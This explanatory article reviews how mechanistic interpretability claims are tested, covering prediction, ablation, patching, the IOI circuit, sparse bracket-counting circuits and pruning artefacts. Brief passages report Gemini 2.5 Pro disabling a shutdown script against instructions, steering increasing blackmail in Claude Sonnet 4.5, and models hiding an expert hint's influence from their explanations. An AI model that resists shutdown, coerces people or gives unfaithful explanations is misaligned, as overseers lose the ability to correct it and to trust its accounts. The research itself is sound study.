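# Predicting or engineering model behaviour as a test of mechanistic interpretations

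## The standard and why a new prediction counts for more

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what neural networks do by studying their internal parts. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight, which is set during training and fixed afterwards. An activation is the number a neuron produces for a particular input, so it can change from one input to the next.

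A mechanistic interpretation is a claim about which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and by what steps. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A neuron in one of the network's middle layers responds to cars, and neurons in earlier layers respond to windows and wheels. The car neuron has positive weights for windows in the upper part of the image patch it covers and for wheels in the lower part. The interpretation is that the car neuron fires when the earlier neurons detect windows and wheels in those positions. Windows, wheels and cars are called features, which are properties of the input that a neuron responds to. A feature can also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer. The features and the weights between them form a circuit.

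Researchers often test such claims by interfering with the network. In an ablation, they remove a part's contribution, say by fixing the wheel neuron at zero, and see whether the car neuron still fires. In activation patching, they copy a value from one run into another, such as the wheel neuron's activation on a photograph of a car into a run on a photograph of an empty road. In steering, they add a chosen vector to a layer's activations to change what the model does. The method for making this vector can be very crude. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes one that Anthropic's researchers made for the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user.

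These operations can show that a part matters. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that they are much weaker evidence of what the part does, because the same effect may fit several accounts of its function. If zeroing the wheel neuron silences the car neuron, the wheel neuron might detect wheels, or it might detect any dark circle. Under one proposal for a harder test, someone who understands a mechanism should be able to predict how the network will behave in a case nobody has tried, or change the network so that it behaves in a way specified beforehand.

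### Predicting what an edit will do

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed a version of this standard in *Zoom In* in March 2020. The paper describes interpretability as a field without an agreed way to evaluate its results, in which some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies. Olah and his colleagues suggested borrowing from natural science by studying a network as a biologist studies an organism and making falsifiable empirical claims about it, meaning claims that some possible observation would show to be wrong. They thought claims about circuits qualify, because anyone who understands a circuit "should be able to predict what will change if you edit the weights". For the car circuit, the prediction might be that swapping the top and bottom weights for wheels and windows gives a neuron that responds more to upside-down cars. For a small enough circuit,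 such claims can be checked by mathematical reasoning about the weights.

The essay acknowledges that claims about circuits are much narrower than claims about what a whole model does. The car circuit shows how wide that gap can be. The next layer of InceptionV1 has no pure car neuron and spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly respond to other things, particularly dogs. Someone could predict the car neuron's activity perfectly and still not know what label the network will give a photograph of a car. Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about circuits, but they presented this as a possibility, not as something they had done.

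The 2020 statement makes prediction a consequence of understanding. A wrong prediction therefore counts against the claim to understand, but a right one doesn't prove it, since someone with a mistaken account can reach the same answer. The essay doesn't say that only someone who understands a model can predict it, and it doesn't rank predictions above other evidence. For neurons that respond to curves, Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments, ranging from photographs that excite the neurons to a set of weights written by hand. For a neuron that responds to dog heads, they call two of the simplest (an image optimised to excite the neuron and a look at the photographs that excite it most) "already quite a strong argument". They leave the weight-editing test of their dog-head circuit to a later article. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by Olah and Jermyn, later defended a central place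 for qualitative results.

### Falsifiable hypotheses and useful tools

Seven months after *Zoom In*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made a sharper complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, arguing that researchers rely too heavily on pictures that feel like explanations. One of their two case studies is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over an input to show which parts of it mattered to the network's decision. Julius Adebayo and colleagues had computed these maps for trained networks before and after resetting the networks' weights, and many of the methods produced nearly the same map both times. A picture that comes out the same whether or not the network has learned anything is not evidence of what it has learned. Saliency maps also did little to help people predict a network's answers. One study with human subjects found no improvement, and another found only a weak one.

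Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a vague claim testable by rewriting one example in stages. They start with the claim that neurons which respond selectively to some feature are "the foundation" of how networks function, which no observation could refute. A weak hypothesis is that, if selectivity matters, such neurons should exist, but finding them shows little because they might exist and do nothing. An average hypothesis is that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. A strong hypothesis is that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to how selective the neurons are, but that if the network instead relies on features spread across many neurons, zeroing the matching direction should do more damage than ablating the single neurons. An ordinary ablation experiment tests only the average hypothesis. The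 strong hypothesis differs by including a rival explanation and the results expected if the rival were right.

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) also rank forms of evidence, though for a different purpose, in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works. They rank lowest a method that merely suggests an interpretation, as when somebody looks at a visualisation, says that it looks like X, and concludes that the neuron detects X. They write that this conflates a hypothesis with a conclusion. A simple prediction that the researcher then checks is somewhat better, for instance that the neuron is active more reliably on inputs containing X. They call this valuable but still not ideal. Ultimately, they want an interpretation to help people do something useful with a model, such as designing new adversarial inputs (inputs built to make the model give a wrong answer), editing a network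 so that its behaviour changes predictably, or reverse-engineering a system. They also favour a benchmark in which an adversary plants a flaw in a model and judges assess how much a tool helps a human find it.

Falsifiability and usefulness usually go together, because an edit designed to produce a specific change in behaviour is also a prediction about that behaviour. But an edit may work for reasons its maker has misunderstood, and a true account of some obscure neuron may be of no use to an engineer.

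### Validation outside interpretability's own terms

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. In the announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team asks researchers to ground their work in a proxy task, an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress towards the real goal. This team's goal is for very capable AI to turn out well. When a project aims at understanding, the proxy task "can just be making some empirical, falsifiable prediction" from the hypothesis and testing it. Examples include a minimal change to a prompt that predictably changes the model's behaviour, and a handcrafted adversarial input.

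In one of its own investigations, the team tested an explanation by changing the prompt. The researchers gave the model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model could disable a shutdown script in the terminal, and sometimes did, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. After reading the model's reasoning text, the team hypothesised that it was simply confused by two instructions it could not both follow. If so, a line in the prompt giving shutdown absolute priority should end the behaviour. With that line added, the model always complied. However, according to a footnote in the post, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the same instruction. The result is also limited as a test of mechanistic interpretations, because nobody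 looked inside the model and the successful prediction supported an explanation that contains no mechanism.

The post says that validation should not be phrased purely in terms of interpretability concepts, and it compares two findings as an example. In the first, a researcher reports that one feature of a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active features at a time) has causal effects and seems, from the inputs that activate it, to represent the model's awareness of being tested. In the second, steering the model with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail. The post calls the first finding worse evidence than the second.

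Nanda gives the reason in a talk from the same month, saying that it is very easy to fool yourself when doing research and that an objective task helps you find true insights. The team had seen this in its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It says it learned little from about the first six months, when it was improving scores for how closely the autoencoders reconstruct activations. It learned far more from testing predictions that could fail. One prediction was that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar kinds of data because it was interpretable, but for the most part it did not.

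This standard is stricter than Olah's in one respect, because the post advises researchers to stop if they have explored for a while and can find no objective task to validate their insight. But that is advice about how to spend research time, and an untested insight may still be correct. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind attributes rigour to falsification together with careful aggregation of evidence from several sources, so its standard, like Olah's, does not treat passing such a test as necessary. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the boldest wording, calling prediction the strongest form of evaluation.

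### Why surprise matters

None of these authors puts a number on how much more a prediction is worth, but a little probability theory shows where the extra weight comes from. Evidence favours one account over another to the extent that the first made it more likely. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(result | account is true) ÷ P(result | rival is true)

Multiply the odds you gave the account before the test by this ratio, and you have the odds you should give it afterwards.

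The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher ablates a neuron and the model gets worse at the task. The probability of this result is 0.9 if the researcher's account is true. It is still 0.6 if a rival account is true, because damaging a network often makes it worse. Suppose the researcher's account also implies that the model will fail on an unusual class of inputs that nobody has tried. The probability of that failure is 0.8 if the researcher's account is true and 0.05 if the rival account is true.

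| Test | If the account is true | If the rival is true | Ratio if the result appears | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation harms performance | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Surprising failure occurs | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.21 |

If the account starts at even odds, the ablation result raises its probability to 60%, while the surprising failure raises it to 94%. If the account starts at 10%, the figures are 14% and 64%. Matching the one surprising failure would take seven independent ablation results of this strength, and ablations of the same network on the same task are rarely independent.

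As the last column shows, both tests count against the account by a factor of between four and five when the predicted result fails to appear. Ablation is therefore a decent way to reject a bad interpretation, but it does little to confirm a good one. The factor of 16 holds only against the rival in the example. Some third account might imply the same odd failure, and the test could not distinguish it from the first.

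It matters that the researcher states the prediction beforehand, even though dates don't appear in this arithmetic, because an account built to fit a result will fit it whether the account is true or false. If the rival explanation is that somebody tailored the account to the data, the fit was close to certain either way, and the ratio falls towards 1. Picking out successes afterwards has a similar effect. A researcher might try twenty unrelated surprising predictions, each with a 0.05 chance of coming true under the rival, and report the one that worked. The chance of at least one success under the rival is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. If the account is true, at least one success was practically guaranteed, so the ratio is about 1.6, hardly better than the single ablation.

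A result therefore counts for more when it influenced neither the account nor the choice of test. This is consistent with the DeepMind post, which allows researchers to pick the proxy task after they have had the insight. One of its examples is a project on sparse autoencoder features that were active when a language model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. By steering the model with these features, the researchers could later make it invent an answer when it would otherwise have said that it didn't know, or the reverse. Google DeepMind concedes that there are many ways to cheat and find some vector that does this, but the team found this one interesting because the search for the features had made no reference to whether the model declined to answer.

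The second column of figures matters most, and a low number there requires a test on which the rival interpretations disagree. Lee and colleagues describe a toy case from translation into Spanish, where the model has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that triggers the masculine article might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. The two readings make the same prediction for every sentence like those in the training data, so a thousand more such sentences would give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. They make different predictions for a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor. For interventions, Hu and colleagues similarly recommend stating the operation that the part supposedly performs, then deriving where the effect should appear, which later quantities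 should change, and which should stay much as they were. Each added detail is one more thing that a rival interpretation would have to match by luck.

The standard also requires the prediction to concern behaviour. An interpretation is meant to explain what the model does, and a test confined to activations can succeed while something else in the network produces the output. Behaviour is also a more independent check, because if one tool supplies both the hypothesis and the test, a flaw in the tool may affect both. Hu and colleagues stress that measurements of a network's internals depend on how the researcher makes them. The results of activation patching, for instance, can vary with the metric and with how the researcher corrupts the input. But behaviour alone can bear out an explanation that doesn't describe a mechanism, as in the Gemini case. A prediction tests a mechanistic interpretation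 only if it follows from the claim about internal parts and would have been surprising without that claim.

### A dissent about timing

Google DeepMind asked Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic, for a view on objective tasks and published a summary of it. According to the summary, Lindsey finds these tasks useful as a last validation step but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. Lindsey's team prefers to take an interesting question and try things until it understands what is going on. In one project, the team asked what the "Assistant", the character that a chatbot presents, consists of inside the model. The researchers worked for a month or two without a crisp goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to track this character. They arrived at an objective task only after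 this, which was to hold that direction at a high value and see whether the model became harder to manipulate without losing capabilities. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the project might have produced nothing if the researchers had started by looking for such a task.

The DeepMind team answers that Lindsey's group has unusually good research taste and early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot left to find, and that most researchers have neither and need the discipline sooner. The two groups disagree about how to find good hypotheses. The likelihood ratio has no bearing on that disagreement, because a check made at the very end counts in full if its outcome played no part in the exploration. Lindsey's way of working may even be better at keeping the outcome out of the exploration. In the steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers wanted to measure how often the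 model misbehaved once it no longer treated its situation as a test. The post says that tuning the steering towards that number would have been "actively bad", because the researchers wanted it to remain an untouched result.

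## Evidence from plausible examples, ablation and patching

The easiest evidence to gather for an interpretation is that it looks right. For example, nearly all the photographs that most excite a neuron may contain curves. Olah and colleagues take this approach further with InceptionV1's curve neurons, giving seven arguments, of very different strength, that the neurons really detect curves. All but the last, which uses hand-written weights, involve only the original network.

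### Six arguments about curves

For the first argument, the researchers optimise an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and they reliably get curves. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the curves must cause the firing rather than merely accompany its cause. But an optimised image shows only what excites the neuron most, and the neuron might still respond weakly to something unrelated. The second argument therefore uses ordinary photographs. Those that excite the neurons strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite them moderately tend to contain flawed or tilted curves, so a common second trigger is unlikely. But photographs can fit more than one interpretation. Many of the images that most excited one curve neuron were of clocks, which would excite a clock detector just as well.

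Looking at what activates a neuron can also refute a label. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and its optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so "cat detector" would be the wrong label.

The third argument tests a prediction. If the neurons detect curves, they should fire for drawn curves near their preferred orientation, whatever the background, and should not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. The neurons responded as expected to the drawings, which contain no clocks. The fourth argument also tests a prediction, by rotating a photograph that excites one curve neuron. As the photograph turns, that neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. Together the neurons cover all 360 degrees. We would not expect unrelated detectors to take over from one another in order.

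The fifth argument is that the weights fit the interpretation. Each curve neuron has strong positive weights, arranged in the shape of a curve, from simpler curve neurons in the layer before, and detectors for opposing orientations inhibit it. Olah and colleagues see no sign of a second cause of firing, but they don't understand many of the smaller weights. The sixth argument is that later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve neurons. This answers Leavitt and Morcos's general worry that a selective neuron may have no use in the network. This test is looser than the drawings, because someone looking for curved features could find them downstream of many neurons.

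Even all six together don't rule out that a curve neuron also fires for some other, rare stimulus, as the essay acknowledges. The drawings and rotations are real predictions, but only of when the neuron fires, not of what the network does as a result.

Hiding a neuron's response from the person sorting images can help keep them from seeing what they hope to see. Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand without knowing how strongly a curve neuron had fired for each. The categories separated cleanly by activation, but Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that made the neuron fire. The researchers traced the neuron's inputs and concluded that many of these images contained subtle curves. They may well be right, but a count of misses fixed beforehand would have been harder to explain away.

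### The discovery of cells

Olah and colleagues expected people to object that such work is too qualitative to be science. They reply that microscopes languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that changed biology.

The defence is strongest when the aim is discovery. InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to image patches with fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, apparently to detect the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. The researchers hadn't expected this feature and were at first confused by it. A benchmark could not have revealed it, because benchmarks score answers to questions somebody has already thought of.

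The same history also shows a limit of pictures as evidence. The essay quotes three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839 to illustrate the value of bold statements that might be false. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Looking through a microscope could establish that cells existed, but it was a much poorer guide to how they formed. A mechanistic interpretation usually claims both that certain features exist and that the network computes or uses them by certain steps. Pictures are better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

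Olah and colleagues give prediction special weight in one place. They suspect that similar features form in many different networks, but call their own evidence for this anecdotal. They write that it would be "extremely strong evidence" if an artificial network led biologists to look for a feature they had not known about, and they then found it in a brain.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Researchers intervene on a model to learn about the steps in its computation. In a much-studied case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finishes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Across 100,000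 such sentences, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and saying the other. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does much the same with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and where. A second group moves this information to the end of the sentence and makes the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary".

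The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's contribution, along chosen routes through the model, with its contribution on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names. A route mattered if this sharply reduced the right name's lead. They also tested whether name movers copy whatever name they attend to. More than 95% of the time, a name fed to one of these heads was among the five words it promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

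The researchers then tested the whole circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, except the model's layers of ordinary neurons. The right name's lead changed by 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be half the story. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one works. Each alone would be perfectly faithful. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and measures the gap between them:

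|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Here F is the average lead of the right name, and the gap should be small for every K. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers had to sample. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. But the circuit failed the hardest completeness test, in which the researchers built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original lead.

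The minimality test checks for unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. They found one for every head, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original lead.

The 87% faithfulness figure is the easiest of these to overrate, because Wang and colleagues found comparable faithfulness in a cruder circuit that left out several kinds of head. Only the completeness test showed a difference between the two circuits, and even there both did about equally badly when K was chosen to make them score as poorly as possible. All three tests used sentences from the same 15 templates that the researchers had used to work out the circuit. However, they separately used the circuit to design inputs that mislead the model.

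### Backups and replacement values

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do something else or only part of the job, had taken over, an effect called self-repair. The researchers suspect that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Someone who ran only the ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

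Self-repair weakens the most useful feature of ablation, its ability to reject bad interpretations. Suppose ablating a part would harm performance 60% of the time if a rival account were true. If a backup lowers the figure under the true account to 60% as well, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the result. The MLP layers in GPT-2 small show a similar problem. The model still did the task well after any one of them except the first was knocked out, but it couldn't do the task at all after every MLP layer beyond the first was knocked out together.

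An ablated component also has to output something, and the choice of output affects the score. Setting it to zero can disrupt later parts of the model, which may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used averages. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, which is half of what the model needs to solve the task, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. "Removing" a head in this work therefore means removing whatever varies among those sentences and keeping the rest.

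In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran the IOI circuit with all activations outside it replaced by activations from a second sentence. They compared the circuit's output with the full model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The average divergence was 0.59 when the second sentence had the same place and object as the first, and 5.15 when the place and object could differ.

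Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the second test is fair, even though researchers had found and checked these circuits under the gentler condition, because nothing in the explanation of the circuit depends on the place or the object. This is a good argument because it derives a prediction from the interpretation. If the account of how the model chooses a name were complete, swapping a shop for a garden outside the circuit should have done little harm.

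### What an average conceals

Faithfulness in the IOI study is a difference between two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the right name leads by 3.5 on each of two sentences in the full model, and by 7 and 0 in the circuit, the circuit gets a perfect score even though it doesn't match the model on either sentence. KL divergence is never negative, so errors can't cancel, but a low average can still hide a few large ones.

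The 2024 study tested three published circuits on a million pairs of sentences each, looking for inputs on which a circuit's output diverged sharply from the full model's. Even under the gentler condition, the worst IOI divergence was 8.83, about fifteen standard deviations above the average of 0.59. Under the harsher condition, the worst was 14.64. On the usual natural-log scale, if the full model were certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 55%, and 8.83 would mean a probability of about one in 7,000.

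These failures occur on ordinary-looking sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to somebody. The full model correctly continues with "Stephen", while the circuit repeats "Jacob". The researchers noticed that kisses and necklaces came up often among the failures, and they speculate that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They did not test this idea, and the worst pair doesn't fit the pattern, since it involves a basketball. Their data included only eight objects to give, so the circuit may do even worse on others.

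A circuit for a different task did much better. GPT-2 small can complete "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and even in the ten worst cases under the harsher condition, the circuit's top answer matched the model's. According to the paper, this circuit does worst when the first year is late in its century and few answers are possible. Researchers could have predicted this, the paper says, though nobody had.

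### An effect that patching creates

Researchers often patch only one direction in a layer's activations to try to isolate a single feature. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can change the model's output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

In a simple example, a layer has two activations, (a, b). In normal runs, a is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for the other, while b is always 0. The output depends only on b. So a carries information about the input without affecting the output, which would change only if b were changed.

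Now patch a run in state (1, 0) with a run in state (−1, 0), but only along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The part of (1, 0) that lies along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). The corresponding part of (−1, 0) is (−0.5, −0.5). Take away the first and add the second:

(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

Patching along the diagonal changes the output from 0 to −1, although a never influences the output. The patch turns part of a difference in a into a change in b, giving b a value that it never has in normal runs. This makes it look as though the diagonal holds the feature and the model uses it, an impression strengthened by the fact that values along the diagonal perfectly separate the two kinds of input.

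In this case, patching the entire state reveals the illusion, because the state becomes (−1, 0) and the output stays at 0. If patching part of a state has a larger effect than patching the whole, the result is misleading. The illusion can be harder to spot in a real model, because patching the whole state may have a genuine effect through some other direction. The risk is especially high when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, since such a search tends to select directions of this kind. Makelov and colleagues found examples in the IOI task and in a model's recall of facts.

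### Stricter causal tests

None of this shows that interventions are useless, and researchers can make the tests stricter. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed one way to do this, causal scrubbing, in 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers replace activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then check that the behaviour persists. A vague hypothesis is hard to test this way because it doesn't specify which inputs are equivalent.

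Wang and colleagues had run a similar test on one step of the IOI circuit. Their account implied that certain heads pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred, but not the name itself. Changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of the effect of disrupting the heads that receive this signal, whereas changing the position had at least 88%. If the heads passed on the name instead, changing the name should have had the larger effect.

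*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) takes a more formal approach. It treats an interpretation as a human-readable program and divides it into steps that match stages of the network. Its axioms require each step to agree with its stage, and the model's output to stay the same when the step replaces the stage. The same must hold for every run of steps starting from the first, because small errors add up. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time, the result is guaranteed to be right only half the time. According to Palumbo and colleagues, causal scrubbing tends to compare final outputs without directly checking that the intermediate steps correspond. They tested four axioms on small models, one of which decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each axiom has to hold with high probability for inputs from a stated distribution, so an interpretation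 can pass and still fail on rare inputs or on inputs outside that distribution.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives confidence intervals that stay valid when researchers monitor results and stop early, so they can certify that a score exceeds a chosen threshold. On the IOI task, a circuit of 13 heads passed a threshold of 90% recovery of the model's normal behaviour after 102 samples, and a circuit of three name movers passed after 110. An incomplete explanation can therefore be certified, because the name movers alone do not explain how the model determines which name to copy. Asiaee notes that the method certifies a score for a chosen metric and set of interventions, not that the metric captures the mechanism. The choice of interventions can greatly affect the score. One simplified version of an image classifier matched the original 99% of the time when each internal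 unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

Researchers can also fix their measurements, controls and decision rules before reading the test data, as Eftekharizadeh (2026) did in *What Would Falsify It?*. The study gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. In three models the hint raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models' explanations seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for signs that the explanations nevertheless drew on the hint. In the most promising case, a direction in the activations predicted the hint very well, and intervening on it had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the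 effect. The result would have passed the usual comparison with a random direction. In a fourth model one measurement did pass, but the edits being compared were of unequal size, which Eftekharizadeh reports as a reason for doubt.

These methods make it much harder for a false causal claim to go undetected. In some of them, the researcher predicts a result before seeing it, but that result is the outcome of an intervention on familiar kinds of input. An interpretation could pass these tests even if researchers learn nothing new from it about how the model will behave.

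The protocol that Barez and colleagues recommend has five parts. The first four check whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the findings survive changes such as a new random seed, and whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific. In the fifth, researchers show an explanation to human subjects, ask them to predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs, and subtract from their accuracy that of subjects who had no explanation. This tests prediction, though the protocol classifies it as human interpretability, and Barez and colleagues warn that such studies are expensive. The unseen inputs can be of a familiar kind, so an explanation that merely summarised the model's usual behaviour might also do well. A fairer comparison group would get such a summary instead of no explanation.

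Lee and colleagues call for prediction most explicitly. They treat falsifiability and reproducibility as minimum conditions, and want interpretations to also predict behaviour under untested conditions, so that researchers can build test sets around the failures an interpretation implies. They judge that none of four common families of method, including sparse autoencoders, yet meets all three standards. One of their examples is a feature associated with refusing requests, which other researchers found using chat conversations and which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They don't give a procedure for making the predictions, but suggest looking at how a model arranges related concepts, such as gender and profession, in its activations. They concede that different measures of that arrangement would predict different failures.

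## Evidence from predicting how a model will fail

A model's mistakes can reveal more about how it works than its correct answers. Georg Lange illustrates this with multiplication. One model might add up y copies of x, and another might use the method children learn at school. If both always get the right product, researchers can't tell them apart by their outputs, even on unfamiliar numbers. Flawed versions are easier to distinguish. For 27 × 3, stopping the addition one step early gives 54, while forgetting to carry gives 61. If an interpretation is detailed enough to imply a particular mistake, researchers can check whether the model makes it.

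### Counting brackets by averaging

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which leaves each neuron with few connections and makes circuits easier to trace. In one of the tasks they studied, the model has to close a list with "]" if the list is flat, such as [1, 2, 3], or "]]" if it is nested, such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]].

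The researchers first pruned the model, using an automatic procedure that freezes as many internal parts as possible at their average activations while keeping performance on the task high. They then spent about a day working out what the remaining parts did. Their account has three steps:

1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the text so far. Most heads give some positions more weight than others, but this one weights them almost equally. It writes the average to a single internal channel, which serves as the model's measure of list depth.
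3. A head two layers later acts as a threshold. It becomes active only if the depth signal is high enough, and then makes the model favour "]]".

The weakness is in the averaging. A model that kept a running total of brackets would not care how long the list was, but an average depends on length as well:

depth signal = opening brackets ÷ tokens so far

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens (words, symbols or fragments that the model processes as single units) gives a signal of 0.2, and the model correctly writes "]]". If the list grows to 20 tokens with no new brackets, the signal falls to 0.1 and the model should treat the list as flat. The mistake should begin at the fourteenth token, where 2 ÷ 14 first falls below 0.15.

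Stray brackets should cause the opposite mistake. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives a signal of 0.1, well below the threshold. Adding a four-token comment with two unmatched opening brackets before the list raises the signal to 3 ÷ 14, or 0.21, so the model should close the flat list with two brackets.

Gao and colleagues found both failures. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model write "]]" after a flat list, and very long nested lists made it write "]". The long-list failure occurred in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit and closely followed the strength of the depth signal.

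The two failures are more informative together than separately, because simpler accounts of the model imply only one of them or neither:

| How the model might work | Long nested list | Stray brackets before a flat list |
|---|---|---|
| Matches each bracket with its partner and ignores comments | Right | Right |
| Keeps a running total of opening brackets | Right | Wrong |
| Copes badly with any long input | Wrong | Right |
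| Averages opening brackets over the text | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that kept a running total and also handled long inputs poorly would fail both tests too. The link between the errors and the depth signal is evidence against this explanation, because general trouble with length gives no reason to expect errors to follow one particular channel.

The long-list attack also worked on similarly capable dense models, which are ordinary models without the weight restriction. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the failure is not a quirk of sparse training. The dense models might count brackets in the same way. Attention weights always add up to one, so any model that counts with an evenly spread attention head will compute an average and have this weakness. But the researchers did not trace a bracket circuit in the dense models, and a failure shared by many models may have many causes.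 If most small models lose track of long lists, this one would probably have done so whatever its circuit. The attack is more useful because it transfers, but for the same reason the long-list failure on its own is weaker evidence for this particular circuit.

The account also simplifies the model. A later layer repeats much of the averaging and strengthens the depth signal, but the researchers left it out of their description and scaled up the earlier layer to compensate. To check this, they replaced the later layer's contribution with a multiple of the earlier layer's, plus a constant, which harmed the model's general performance about a sixth as much as deleting the contribution did. They also acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, because activations that supposedly mean the same thing are not always interchangeable.

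### Circuits that pruning creates

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results and then tried to show that the pruned circuits misdescribe the model. The replication tested two-layer models trained on simple stories on three language tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable.

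Drori then invented a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which a sentence about a boy should continue with "is" and one about a girl with "when". No model had learned this rule. Pruning still found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, with about 30 parts compared with about 10 for the real task. If pruning can produce a circuit for something the model doesn't do, a small circuit with a good score is poor evidence that the model contains that mechanism.

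Drori also compared parts of the circuits before and after pruning. One attention head concentrated on the name in the sentence in the original model, but in the pruned model it spread its attention evenly and got the right answer by carrying information that was strong at names and almost absent elsewhere. Another component distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

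Drori's last test used a simplified form of the indirect object task, in which the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". All the sentences used for pruning contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target score produced circuits that were almost always wrong on them. Anyone who trusted one of these circuits would have wrongly predicted that the full model would fail on these sentences too.

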